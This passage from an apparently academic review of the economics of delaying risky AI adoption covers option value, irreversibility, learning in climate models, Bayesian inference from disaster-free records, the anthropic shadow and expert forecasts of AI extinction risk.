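Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as deployment. If the AGI is 95% likely to be safe, V must be at least 6.3 times I, compared with 1.05 times if failure cost only the investment. Tan compares benefits and costs at the moment of deployment and leaves it to future research to value the option to wait. If V also fluctuated as in the earlier example and π stayed at 95%, the multiplier of 2 would apply to the whole expected cost, and the trigger would be about 12.6 times I. A worse catastrophe would raise the expected cost but not the multiplier.

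Tan also lets π rise with the time spent on safety research. After τ years, π is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of that research. With λ at 10% a year, the AGI is 63% likely to be safe after ten years and 95% likely after thirty, and the planner's threshold falls from about 60 times I to 6.3 times I. Tan calls this safety learning, but the research makes the AGI safer rather than revealing how dangerous it is.

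These thresholds measure everything in money, and V can grow without limit, but utility may be bounded. With gamma at 2, Jones's cutoff for acceptable risk was only 7.1%, even if AI made consumption infinite without lengthening lives. There is therefore no value of V at which a planner who puts the risk at 10% should adopt AI. Only a lower estimate of the risk, or progress on safety, can change the decision.

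The remaining assumption, that society can still act later, fails if somebody else builds the AI first. McDonald and Siegel's result about sudden drops in V suggests a lower trigger in that case, but their investor loses only the project, while a society that waits still loses everything if somebody else builds a lethal AI.

The risk of a catastrophe can also have little effect on an optimal policy. Pindyck described a model by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher in which a climate catastrophe permanently reduces utility to zero. The catastrophe strikes at random, and more pollution makes it more likely. According to Pindyck, this uncertainty only raises the effective discount rate. It gives the planner no information about whether the danger is real, which would be the reason to wait.

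Recent work on AI has not combined all these elements. Tan includes catastrophe but does not value the option to wait, and cites a 2022 paper by Wim Naudé and Thomas Gries as a model of investment timing for a single AGI developer. Tewari values the option to wait, but for a company whose AI cannot cause a catastrophe. The company can deploy AI now, wait a period to see how much the technology improves, or pay for a small pilot that teaches its staff how to use it. Faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment. Suppose today's system would capture only half of next year's improvement, and the company is 90% likely to want the improved AI. Leaving aside anything the company would learn by deploying, better prospects for next year then make waiting more attractive relative to deploying now.

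In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting when what the staff learn from it is worth more than it costs. A company that abandons a disappointing pilot loses only what it spent. A society can limit its losses this way only if the pilot is too small or too well contained to cause the catastrophe.

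## When expecting to learn calls for less caution now

In the forest example, expecting to learn favoured restraint because clearing the trees closed off a later choice and the planner learned nothing from it. Early action often has other effects, such as leaving society richer or poorer when the information arrives, causing damage that later restraint can offset, or producing the information itself. In these cases, a planner who expects to learn may do best to take more risk now than one who doesn't.

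### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out a general test for the direction. A planner chooses the level x of some activity, evidence arrives, and the planner then makes a second choice. Let p be the planner's posterior, with a probability for each way the world might be, and let J(x, p) be the highest expected welfare that the planner can then reach. The test concerns the marginal value of x, which is how much J changes when x is slightly higher. Better information

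- lowers the best x if this marginal value is a concave function of p, meaning a curve that bends downwards;
- raises the best x if it is a convex function of p, meaning a curve that bends upwards;
- can do either if it is neither concave nor convex, depending on the evidence.

Better information spreads out the beliefs a planner might end up with, but their average must still equal the prior, because nobody can expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction. A planner who puts the chance of danger at 50% might move to 20% or 80% after a modest study, and to 0% or 100% after a perfect one. This spread raises the average height of a convex curve and lowers that of a concave one. So if the marginal value of x is convex in the planner's beliefs, an extra unit of x is worth more on average to a planner who will be well informed.

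The forest example passes this test. Let p be the chance of a useful drug. In the second period, the forest is worth 180p + 20 on average and the farmland 100. Having preserved the forest therefore adds 180p − 80 when that is positive, and nothing otherwise, because the planner would then clear it. This extra value is convex in p because it stays at zero until p reaches about 44% and then rises steadily. At the prior of 40%, it is zero. With perfect information, it has a 40% chance of being 100 and is otherwise zero, so it averages 40, the same quasi-option value as before. Epstein proved a similar result for a planner who can turn farmland into highways but can't turn it back.

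In another of Epstein's examples, expecting news can lead a person to spend more now, even though spending is irreversible. The person divides a fixed sum of money between three periods. The return on savings in the last period is uncertain, and news about it arrives before the second period's saving decision. The prospect of news reduces spending in the first period if gamma is below 1, makes no difference with log utility, and increases spending if gamma is above 1. News makes savings more useful, but it also makes the person better off later, which reduces the need to save.

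The value of information gives another way to state the same test. A plan's value with news is its value without news plus the value the news adds. Expecting news therefore lowers the best x if the news adds less value at higher x, and raises it if the news adds more. Gilotte and de Lara (2005), in *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information*, gave a general sufficient condition for comparing first decisions with and without news. Their condition also covers cases where the planner's own actions affect the risk or produce the evidence.

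### Better science and a toxic product

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether the prospect of better science justifies early precautions against a product that may be toxic. Society consumes an amount c1 of the product now and c2 later. A fraction d of the first amount is still toxic in the second period, and each toxic unit does an unknown amount of damage, x. Consumption in the second period, after the damage, is

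c2 − x·(d·c1 + c2).

Scientists report on x before society chooses c2.

Whether better science lowers or raises consumption of the product today depends on two features of the utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures dislike of risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly somebody saves as a precaution against future risks. Better science reduces consumption today only if P is greater than 2A. This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. If relative risk aversion γ is constant, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. With γ above 1, better science raises consumption today.

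Better science has two opposing effects on how cautious society should be today. It helps society avoid damage and so leaves it better off later, which weakens the reason for caution now. But it also makes later consumption more variable, because society will respond to what scientists report, and a prudent society keeps something in reserve against that variability.

With constant gamma, better science has the same effect as multiplying society's later resources by some factor k. Each unit held back today then provides k units of later consumption, but each of those is worth k^(−γ) times as much, because society is richer. The value of holding back is therefore multiplied by k^(1−γ). If k is 1.1, that value rises by 4.9% at a gamma of 0.5, stays the same at a gamma of 1 (log utility), and falls by 9.1% at a gamma of 2.

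Irreversibility complicates the result. Gollier and colleagues added a rule that society cannot remove the product from the environment faster than it decays. In their numerical example, the probability of high damage starts at 50%, and the most informative reports move it to 70% or 30%. With gamma at 0.5, the prospect of those reports cuts consumption today from 10 to 4 without the rule, and to below 2 with it. With log utility, the reports matter only if they are informative enough for society to want to undo its earlier consumption. With gamma at 2, consumption today rises steadily as the science improves if there is no rule, but with the rule a small improvement can either lower or raise it.

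These results hold for a particular family of utility functions, which includes all those with constant gamma. For any function outside it, Gollier and colleagues proved that better science reduces exposure in some cases and increases it in others. The value of gamma is also disputed, and they cite econometric estimates from 0.1 to 100.

### Why gamma matters less for extinction

Some of the most cautious results from one-shot AI models, such as Jones's shorter running times and Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit, rely on a gamma well above 1. If the toxic-product model applied to AI, the same high gamma could make the prospect of learning a reason to use more AI now. With a gamma below 1, which Lashkari prefers, much more risk would be acceptable in one-shot models, and learning would favour restraint. So someone who argues for caution from a high gamma can't assume that learning strengthens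 the case.

But the toxic-product model describes lost consumption. People survive the damage, and gamma matters because it determines how much they will miss what they have lost. Extinction works differently. Suppose that early AI use, x, brings an extinction risk of εx and has no other effect on later choices. Let V(p) be the best that the survivors can expect after the news. Then

J(x, p) = (1 − εx)·V(p),

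and the marginal value of x is −ε·V(p). V is convex, because the survivors choose the best response to whatever they learn, so −ε·V(p) is concave. By Epstein's test, better information lowers x at any gamma. The prospect of learning makes the future more valuable, and extinction would lose all of it.

The earlier illustration with Jones's numbers gives a similar answer at either value of gamma. If the news will come soon enough, the planner should not run the AI before then. But the main reason in that illustration is that society cannot undo the time it has already spent running the AI.

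The gamma condition is therefore more relevant to harms that people would survive, such as economic disruption, than to extinction. Many AI systems could cause both kinds of harm, so expecting to learn can favour using them more because of one kind and less because of the other.

### Later correction and sunk costs in climate policy

Economists have debated the same question about greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Many took the irreversibility effect to mean that governments should cut emissions more now if they expect to learn more about the damage. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his test does not establish this conclusion.

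A made-up example shows how learning can justify higher emissions now. Emissions of a now and b later bring benefits of a − a²/2 and b − b²/2, and cause damage of x·(a + b)²/2. The severity x is either 0 or 2, with equal odds.

| | Emissions now | Later, if harmless | Later, if harmful | Total, if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner never learns x | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Planner learns x before choosing b | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

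The planner who expects to learn emits 50% more in the first period than one who does not. If emissions turn out to be harmful, this planner stops emitting completely, and total emissions end up lower than they would have been without learning. Each unit emitted today does less damage on average, because later cuts will keep the total down when damage is severe.

Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical climate model to include learning and found that, for most parameter values, expecting to learn justified less abatement now. Their theoretical example, like the one above, used quadratic functions. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, confirmed the result for quadratic functions but showed that it can disappear or reverse with other functions.

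Later correction works for emissions because the damage builds up slowly and people are still there to respond. It could also work for an AI risk that grows with total use, provided disaster does not happen before people learn about the risk. But if each year of use brings an immediate chance of extinction, as in Jones's simple model, later restraint cannot make up for an early disaster.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the conflict in Pindyck's scrubber example. Emitting less now can avoid irreversible damage, but it requires investment in pollution control that may prove unnecessary. According to Gollier and colleagues, Kolstad's model requires society to control at least as many emissions in the next period as in the present one. A government that cannot relax its policy after good news has a reason to start with a weaker one.

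In the empirical model in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), the accumulation of greenhouse gases had no significant effect and sunk costs had a small one. A temporary carbon tax appeared likely to be better than a permanent one. The same reasoning makes a temporary restriction on AI easier to justify than one that would be hard to lift.

Other researchers have found more support for early action. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* uses data from a combined model of climate and economy to show that environmental irreversibility outweighs investment irreversibility in most cases. The option value of a precautionary policy was about half of the policy's opportunity cost.

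Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argued that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. They found that it fails when people are reluctant to let consumption vary between periods. Gamma measures this reluctance in the standard utility function, so the effect fails when gamma is high, much as in the toxic-product model. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, concluded that the general advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects interfere.

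### Learning can favour less flexible choices

Salanié and Treich showed that the usual case for waiting, that a planner who expects to learn should keep plans flexible, depends on what flexibility means. The irreversibility effect is reliable when early action affects the future only by ruling out some later choices completely, as in Arrow and Fisher's forest. It is unreliable if the planner can still reverse course at a cost that rises smoothly. In a version of the forest with smooth costs, whether expecting to learn calls for more or less caution now depends on how quickly the curvature of those costs changes, which few governments would know about their own policies.

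They explain that when the direction is clear and no hard limit restricts later choices, the prospect of learning favours early decisions that make later mistakes more harmful, because a well-informed planner will make fewer of them.

Suppose a government can build a flexible system, in which a wrong choice later costs 20, or a rigid one, in which it costs 60. The rigid system is otherwise better by 5. If the government expects to choose wrongly 30% of the time, mistakes will cost 6 on average with the flexible system and 18 with the rigid one, so it should build the flexible one. If better information will cut the error rate to 5%, those averages fall to 1 and 3, and it should build the rigid one.

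This answer changes if mistakes are severe enough. The rigid system in the example is better only when the error rate is below 12.5%. If the losses from its mistakes were 4,000 larger than the flexible system's, rather than 40 larger, the error rate would have to be below one in 800. Information about the danger of AI would need to be extremely reliable to justify giving up the ability to recover from a fatal error.

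Spending on protection can also fall when people expect to learn more about a risk. Salanié and Treich described an investor who first pays for protection against accidents, then learns how likely accidents are, and finally decides how much capital to expose to them. The benefit of protection depends on the probability of an accident multiplied by the amount exposed. The investor will expose more capital after learning that accidents are unlikely and less after learning that they are likely, so there is less to protect when protection would be most useful.

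The outcome again depends on the curvature of the profit function. If the profit from extra capital is inversely proportional to the amount already in use, as with a logarithmic profit function, the two responses cancel out and the prospect of news has no effect on protection. If it is inversely proportional to the square of that amount, and the chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, expecting to learn which is correct reduces the marginal value of protection by about 11%. If the profit from extra capital falls more slowly than in the logarithmic case, the prospect of news increases spending on protection.

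The example has a counterpart in AI, where society can pay for safety measures before it knows how dangerous a system is and decide later how widely to use it. Expecting to learn may then justify spending less on safety now, but only if the later decision will depend on what society learns about the danger.

### When a first stage makes a test possible

Acting early may also be the only way to get the evidence. Suppose society can develop an AI in two stages, and that the status quo is worth 100 and extinction zero. The first stage carries a 1% risk of extinction but makes it possible to test, with perfect accuracy, whether the second stage is safe. There is a 70% chance that it is safe, in which case completing it yields 130. If it is unsafe, completing it kills everyone.

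Without a test, the second stage is worth 0.7 × 130, or 91. This is less than the status quo, so society has no reason to begin the first stage. With the test, society continues if the result is good and returns to the status quo if it is bad. Starting is then worth

0.99 × (0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 100) = 119.8.

Society should therefore start because it expects to learn. The prospect of information raises the extinction risk society should accept from zero to 1%. If starting were the only way to get the test, it would be worthwhile at any first-stage risk below about 17%.

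Epstein's reasoning applies here too, but it leads to the opposite conclusion from the forest example. A society that declines the first stage gets 100 whether or not the technology is safe. One that takes it gets 0.99 times the larger of 100 and 130p, where p is the probability of safety after the test. The gain from starting is convex in p, so better information favours starting. Society has to go ahead in order to use the test result, whereas the forest planner had to hold back in order to use the news.

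The conclusion depends on how the evidence arrives. If laboratory work could provide the same test without the first stage, waiting for it would be worth 121 before discounting for the delay. At a 2% discount rate, waiting would be better than starting now if the laboratory work took less than about three years. Learning by waiting and learning by doing can therefore favour opposite choices even when they provide the same information. The economist Joshua Gans has built a model of AI adoption in which evidence comes only from use.

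A less reliable test can still justify starting, but at a greater risk. If the test gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the AI is safe, starting is worth 114.7. The total chance of extinction is then about 4%, most of it from dangerous systems that pass the test. The test helps only if society is willing to stop. If society would complete the second stage whatever the result, starting is worth only 90.1.

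Taking less risk can also produce evidence. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* explains that even people who doubt that humans cause global warming have a reason to cut emissions, because the climate's response would help reveal the cause. Raising emissions would also be informative but would be harder to reverse. Similarly, withdrawing an AI system from some uses could show how much it contributes to a harm that people survive, though it would reveal less about a catastrophe that has never happened.

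### Which way learning pushes

Compared with a world in which no news is coming, the prospect of learning favours *less* AI use now when

- evidence will arrive with time or laboratory work, and early use does something that society cannot undo;
- early use brings an immediate risk of extinction and produces little evidence, whatever the value of gamma;
- the harm is a loss of consumption that grows with total use, and gamma is below 1.

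It favours *more* AI use now when

- the evidence comes only from use, the early stage is much less dangerous than the later ones, and society will stop if the result is bad;
- harm builds up slowly enough for later restraint to make up for early use;
- precautions are costly to reverse, and delaying them briefly adds little danger;
- the harm is a loss of consumption, gamma is above 1, and society is unlikely to want to undo its early use.

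It makes *no difference* when no possible news would change what society does later.

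## How fast evidence settles the odds of a rare catastrophe

The value of waiting depends on how soon the uncertainty shrinks. For a rare catastrophe, often the only evidence is that it hasn't happened yet. A planner can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to calculate how much this should lower the estimated risk.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a technology is either dangerous or safe, and the planner's prior probability that it is dangerous is m. A dangerous technology causes a disaster at a constant hazard rate r, so it gets through t years without one with probability e^(−rt). A safe technology always does. The posterior probability of danger is the chance that the technology is dangerous and has stayed quiet, divided by the total chance of a quiet record:

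posterior = m·e^(−rt) / [m·e^(−rt) + 1 − m].

Acemoglu and Lensman use this formula in their model of gradual adoption. If m is 20%, the probability of danger falls as follows:

| Years without disaster | r = 1% a year | r = 5% a year | r = 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 3% |
| 20 | 17% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 14% | 3% | under 0.01% |

In odds, a 10% chance of danger is 1 to 9, and a 1% chance is 1 to 99. To get from 10% to 1%, the planner needs evidence that is 11 times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous. That takes about 48 years without a catastrophe if r is 5%, since e^(0.05 × 48) is about 11. It takes 12 years if r is 20%, and 240 years if r is 1%. At a discount rate of 2%, a benefit that arrives 48 years late is worth 38% as much as the same benefit today.

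A year without a disaster is evidence of safety only if the disaster could have happened that year. A technology may have a perfect record simply because nobody uses it. With a step hazard, where the danger comes with each advance, the planner should count advances without a disaster rather than years without one.

If the disaster is extinction and using the technology is the only way to learn whether it is dangerous, gathering this evidence is also very risky. A dangerous technology with r at 5% has a 10-in-11 chance of causing the disaster within 48 years. A planner who starts with a 10% probability that the technology is dangerous, and hopes to lower it to 1% through use, therefore accepts a 9.1% chance of extinction along the way. A different hazard rate would change how long this takes but not the 9.1%.

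Accidents that people survive make learning faster and safer. Suppose a dangerous technology also causes a visible accident every two years on average, while a safe one never does. After about four and a half years with neither an accident nor a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 10% to 1%. If society abandons the technology at the first accident, the chance of extinction while the planner is learning is 0.8% instead of 9.1%. The evidence is weaker if safe technologies have accidents too.

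The planner usually doesn't know the hazard rate r either. Suppose the 20% prior probability of danger consists of 10% on a hazard rate of 5% a year and 10% on a rate of 0.5%. After 40 quiet years, the total probability of danger is still 11%, compared with 3% if the rate were known to be 5%. Most of that 11% is on the lower rate, because quiet years are much weaker evidence against a low hazard rate than against a high one.

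### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a record with no failures. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance that none fails is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred clean trials give a limit of 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). Lowering the limit to one in a million requires three million clean trials.

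The rule also applies to years. Forty years without a catastrophe put the hazard rate below 7.5% a year. That is little help with Jones's models, where the choice between 40 years of AI and none depends on whether the rate is 1% or 2%. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes 150 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out 1% takes 300.

The rule ignores the prior, so a 95% confidence limit does not mean a 95% probability that the technology is safer than the limit. Sixty years without a catastrophe are enough to reject a hazard rate of 5% a year. But a planner who began 90% sure that the technology was dangerous at that rate should still think there is a 31% chance that it is, while one who began at 20% should put the chance at 1.2%.

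The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. A thousand safe flights are weak evidence that an aircraft will be safe with a new engine, and the same problem arises when developers replace an AI system with a more capable one.

### How long learning takes in climate models

Economists have studied the speed of learning most carefully for climate change. The central unknown is *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists' likely range for it has not narrowed significantly since the 1970s, as Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier point out in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025).

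In 1999, David Kelly and Charles Kolstad put a Bayesian planner into a model of the climate and the economy. The planner did not know the heat capacity of the ocean and tried to learn it from global temperatures, which also varied randomly with the weather. Learning took about 90 years on average, far longer than most people expected at the time. Leach's *The Climate Change Learning Curve* finds that learning may take thousands of years when the planner knows neither the effect of carbon on temperature nor how far one year's temperature carries over into the next.

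These results suggest that the planner would lose little by ignoring the prospect of learning. Kelly and Tan (2013) disagreed in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, because a planner may not need to know the exact climate sensitivity. The usual estimates of climate sensitivity have a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Very high values would cause by far the most harm, so a planner who could rule them out would know most of what matters for policy.

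Kelly and Tan's planner starts with an average estimate of 2.76°C for climate sensitivity and a one-in-six chance that the true value is above 4.26°C. Each year the planner observes the temperature and updates. Kelly and Tan ran 150 simulations for each of 50 possible true values and weighted the results by each value's prior probability. They counted the years until the planner could reject any sensitivity at least 1.5°C above the current average estimate.

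| What the planner must learn | Average time |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity is not in the tail, with 99% confidence | 9 years |
| Sensitivity is not in the tail, with 99.9% confidence | 15 years |
| The same two tests, with slow heat transfer to the ocean added | 16 and 24 years |
| Sensitivity to within 5%, with 95% confidence | 80 years |

A few ordinary years are enough to make very high sensitivities implausible, because they were never very probable, but only if the true sensitivity is moderate. If it is very high, rejecting still higher values can take 90 years or more.

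### Why noise and extra unknowns slow learning

Kelly and Tan's equations show where the time goes. In their model, a fraction b of last year's warming carries over to this year, the greenhouse gases add some more, and the weather adds random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.11°C. The planner has to learn b. The precision of the planner's estimate, defined as 1 divided by its variance, rises each year by

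(T/σ)²,

where T is the warming so far. With 1°C of warming, each year adds about 83 units of precision. If the weather were twice as noisy, it would add only about 21, and learning would take roughly four times as long. Emissions matter as well, because more warming makes the signal clearer. Kelly and Kolstad had already noted the resulting trade-off, in which a planner who controls emissions also learns more slowly.

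Climate sensitivity in this model is roughly 0.97/(1 − b), so a given change in b has a larger effect on sensitivity as b approaches 1. If the true sensitivity is 2.76°C, b is 0.65, and the planner has to rule out 0.77. If it is 5°C, b is 0.81, and the planner has to rule out 0.85. The second gap is a third as wide as the first, so telling the two values apart takes about nine times as much precision.

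A second unknown can be worse than noise, because different combinations of the two unknowns may fit the same record. Air pollution, for example, cools the planet by an uncertain amount. Observed warming of 1°C might be 1.3°C from carbon dioxide minus 0.3°C from pollution, or 2°C minus 1°C. Averaging over more years removes weather noise but doesn't separate these two explanations unless carbon dioxide and pollution start to move differently. Bauer and colleagues expect the explanations to become somewhat easier to separate, because in most scenarios pollution falls while carbon dioxide accumulates.

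The same difficulty affects safety records. If a disaster requires both a dangerous malfunction and a failure of the safeguards, 300 trials without a disaster put the chance of both below 1%. But the same record could arise because the malfunction is rare, or because it happens every time and the safeguards catch it 99 times in 100. In the second case, relaxing the safeguards because of the good record would be a serious mistake.

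Bauer and colleagues tested how a planner learns about climate sensitivity when every parameter of their climate model is uncertain, including the deep ocean's heat capacity, which they say earlier studies took as known. They generated artificial temperature and ocean data from 2020 onwards for several possible values of sensitivity. If the true value is 3°C, the planner's 5th-to-95th-percentile range narrows by 42% by 2050. If it is about 5°C, the range is still 2.9°C wide in 2100, and the central estimate is off by 16%. Depending on the true value, the range after thirty years of data is between 40% and 109% of its original width, so the planner can end up less certain than at the start.

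High sensitivities are hard to confirm because much of the extra warming arrives only after the deep ocean responds, which can take centuries. The *transient* response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year, is much easier to learn. By 2100 the central estimate was within 1.5% of the truth in every case. A planner who only needs to know about the next few decades can therefore learn much faster than one who needs to know where the climate will finally settle.

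Kelly and Tan's estimate of 9 to 15 years is probably optimistic, since the planner in their model knows everything about the climate except one number. Their more general point still holds. Option value depends on how soon the planner can rule out the possibilities that would change the decision, and this can happen long before the planner knows the exact answer.

In Jones's simple model with log utility, however, those possibilities are close together. A planner who thinks hazard rates of 1% and 2% are equally likely would need 220 years without a catastrophe to become 90% sure that the rate is 1%.

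### What faster learning does to policy

Kelly and Tan also calculated how the prospect of learning changes emissions today. A planner who is uncertain about climate sensitivity and never learns emits 38% less than one who knows sensitivity equals the average estimate. A planner who expects to learn emits only 19% less. The prospect of learning lowers the extra carbon tax that uncertainty justifies from $22.94 to $8.84 a ton. Kelly and Tan call the early rejection of high sensitivity values "tail learning" in the published version, *Learning and climate feedbacks* (2015).

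Hwang, Reynès and Tol, in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, likewise found that a planner who can learn makes less effort to cut emissions than one who cannot. The fatter the tail, the more learning offsets its effect.

Both results depend on being able to correct course. If the true sensitivity is 5°C, Kelly and Tan's planner gets emissions to within 1% of the ideal level in 14 years, then keeps them slightly lower than a fully informed planner would for decades to make up for the early excess. No such correction is possible after extinction. Kelly and Tan also cut off the temperature distribution at 26.8°C. Without some limit, their planner would pay an infinite amount to avoid the tail, even after any finite amount of learning.

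Years without a catastrophe do not always justify relaxing a policy, either. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), the planner doesn't know whether climate change will have very large impacts, and considers them less likely with each year that passes without them. Yet the best carbon price starts slightly higher than it would if the planner were sure of the median estimate of damage, and it rises gradually over the next century. The price tends to rise with income, and Gerlagh and Liski found that the planner's growing optimism about the climate was not enough to reverse this.

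### When evidence leads away from the truth

All these calculations assume that the truth is among the possibilities the planner considers. If it isn't, the planner can become more confident and less accurate as data accumulate, which researchers call *negative learning*.

The ozone layer is a well-known case. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. As chemists refined their measurements of the reactions, the projected damage shrank. By 1984, models implied that emissions at their 1980 level would eventually deplete total ozone by only 2–4%, which supported many governments' decision to wait and learn more. Then scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chemists had assumed that reactions on the surfaces of particles were too slow to matter. The models therefore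 left them out, and better measurements of the other reactions could not have revealed the mistake.

Estimates of the danger from the West Antarctic ice sheet changed in a similar way. Scientists took its melting seriously in early assessments, then became less worried during the 1990s. Their opinion started to change again after sections of the Larsen ice shelf collapsed rapidly.

In one set of simulations with DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, the true climate contains an extra feedback that raises long-run warming by 40%, but the planner's model lacks it. The planner explains the extra warming by raising its estimate of climate sensitivity. Because the feedback works differently from sensitivity, the planner's warming forecasts are still too low, and forecasts for a century ahead get worse between 2000 and 2080. The planner cuts emissions too little, at an expected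 cost of $1.1 trillion. If the missing feedback cools the planet instead, the planner cuts emissions too much, but the expected cost is only about $10 billion.

The quiet-years formula can fail in the same way. Suppose the planner puts the chance that the technology is dangerous at 20%, and assumes that a dangerous technology would carry a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe from the start. After 30 quiet years, the formula lowers the chance of danger to 5%. But suppose half of the original 20% should have been assigned to a danger that starts only in year 30, perhaps because it needs a more advanced version of the technology. The correct probability is then 13%. If the late danger is real, the planner will have spent 30 years growing more confident that a dangerous technology is safe.

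Bad luck can also mislead a planner whose model is correct. If r is 5%, a dangerous technology has a 61% chance of causing no disaster in its first ten years, and if it causes none, the planner will think it safer than before. More data will eventually correct this error, but may not correct a wrong model. Accidents that should not happen under the model are therefore particularly informative, because they can show that the model is missing something.

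### The record that survivors see

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the historical record makes the world look safer than it is, because nobody survives their own extinction to record it. Imagine 100 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and suppose each eruption has a 90% chance of killing all the inhabitants. On average, 50 planets have an eruption, and five of those keep their inhabitants. Of the 55 planets that still have anyone to study the past, only five, or 9%, have an eruption in their record, while the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

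This ratio is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history provides no reliable estimate of the probability of events that nobody would survive. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived more energetic collisions with cosmic rays for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues thought this argument should provide no comfort, because observers would find that their planet had survived however dangerous such collisions were.

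Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that the 5.5 is the wrong figure for estimating the rate, because it describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate. Someone estimating the rate must also account for having survived, which is itself evidence that the rate is low.

For example, suppose life has survived ten periods in which the same volcano erupted once, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 9%.

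- Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 170 to 1, because at the higher rate life would almost certainly have ended by now.
- Given survival, finding an eruption in the record favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues described.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 40 to 1, exactly as it would for a coin that landed heads once in ten tosses.

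Thomas also imagined a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian and the Earthling have the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended.

Thomas's reply is convincing for the models in this section. The quiet-years formula already includes the chance of survival, e^(−rt), so it needs no further correction when the disaster is extinction. Thomas expects one step to remain controversial, though, because some philosophers think people should reason as if they did not yet know who they were. On that view, the number of people who ever live can affect the probabilities.

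The strength of a clean record as evidence depends mainly on its length. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the rate of natural extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year. For a technology that people have used for ten years without a catastrophe, the same rule gives an upper limit of 30% a year.

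## What delay has taught about AI alignment

A clean record shows little about a technology as new as advanced AI, so a planner who waits is mostly hoping for other evidence, such as expert judgement, safety tests or research on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Several years of such evidence now exist, but they are an imperfect guide to what a pause would teach. Developers kept building stronger systems throughout, so the evidence mixes learning by waiting with learning by doing. Some of the research is also progress on safety rather than information.

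### Expert forecasts

From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions) forecast threats to humanity and debated them in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1% (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of debate. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

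The institute then tried a smaller group and a narrower subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. Together they looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither side's estimates changed much during the study. Participants expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

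The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the danger will arrive.

The value of settling this disagreement depends on the planner's utility function. In Jones's adoption model, with 10% growth and gamma at 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk was 4.9%. If we read the forecasts loosely as the risk from adopting AI, a planner who agrees with the sceptics would adopt it and one who agrees with the worried group would not. With gamma close to 1, the limit was 35%, so both planners would adopt AI, and learning which group is right would not change their decisions.

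Two groups can learn from the same evidence without their estimates converging. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes's rule, the sceptics' estimate rises from 0.12% to 1.2% and the worried group's from 20% to 71%, so the gap widens from 20 points to 70. Equally strong evidence of safety would instead narrow the gap from 20 points to 2.4. Individual participants neither changed their own estimates much nor expected to, which is stronger evidence that they learned little.

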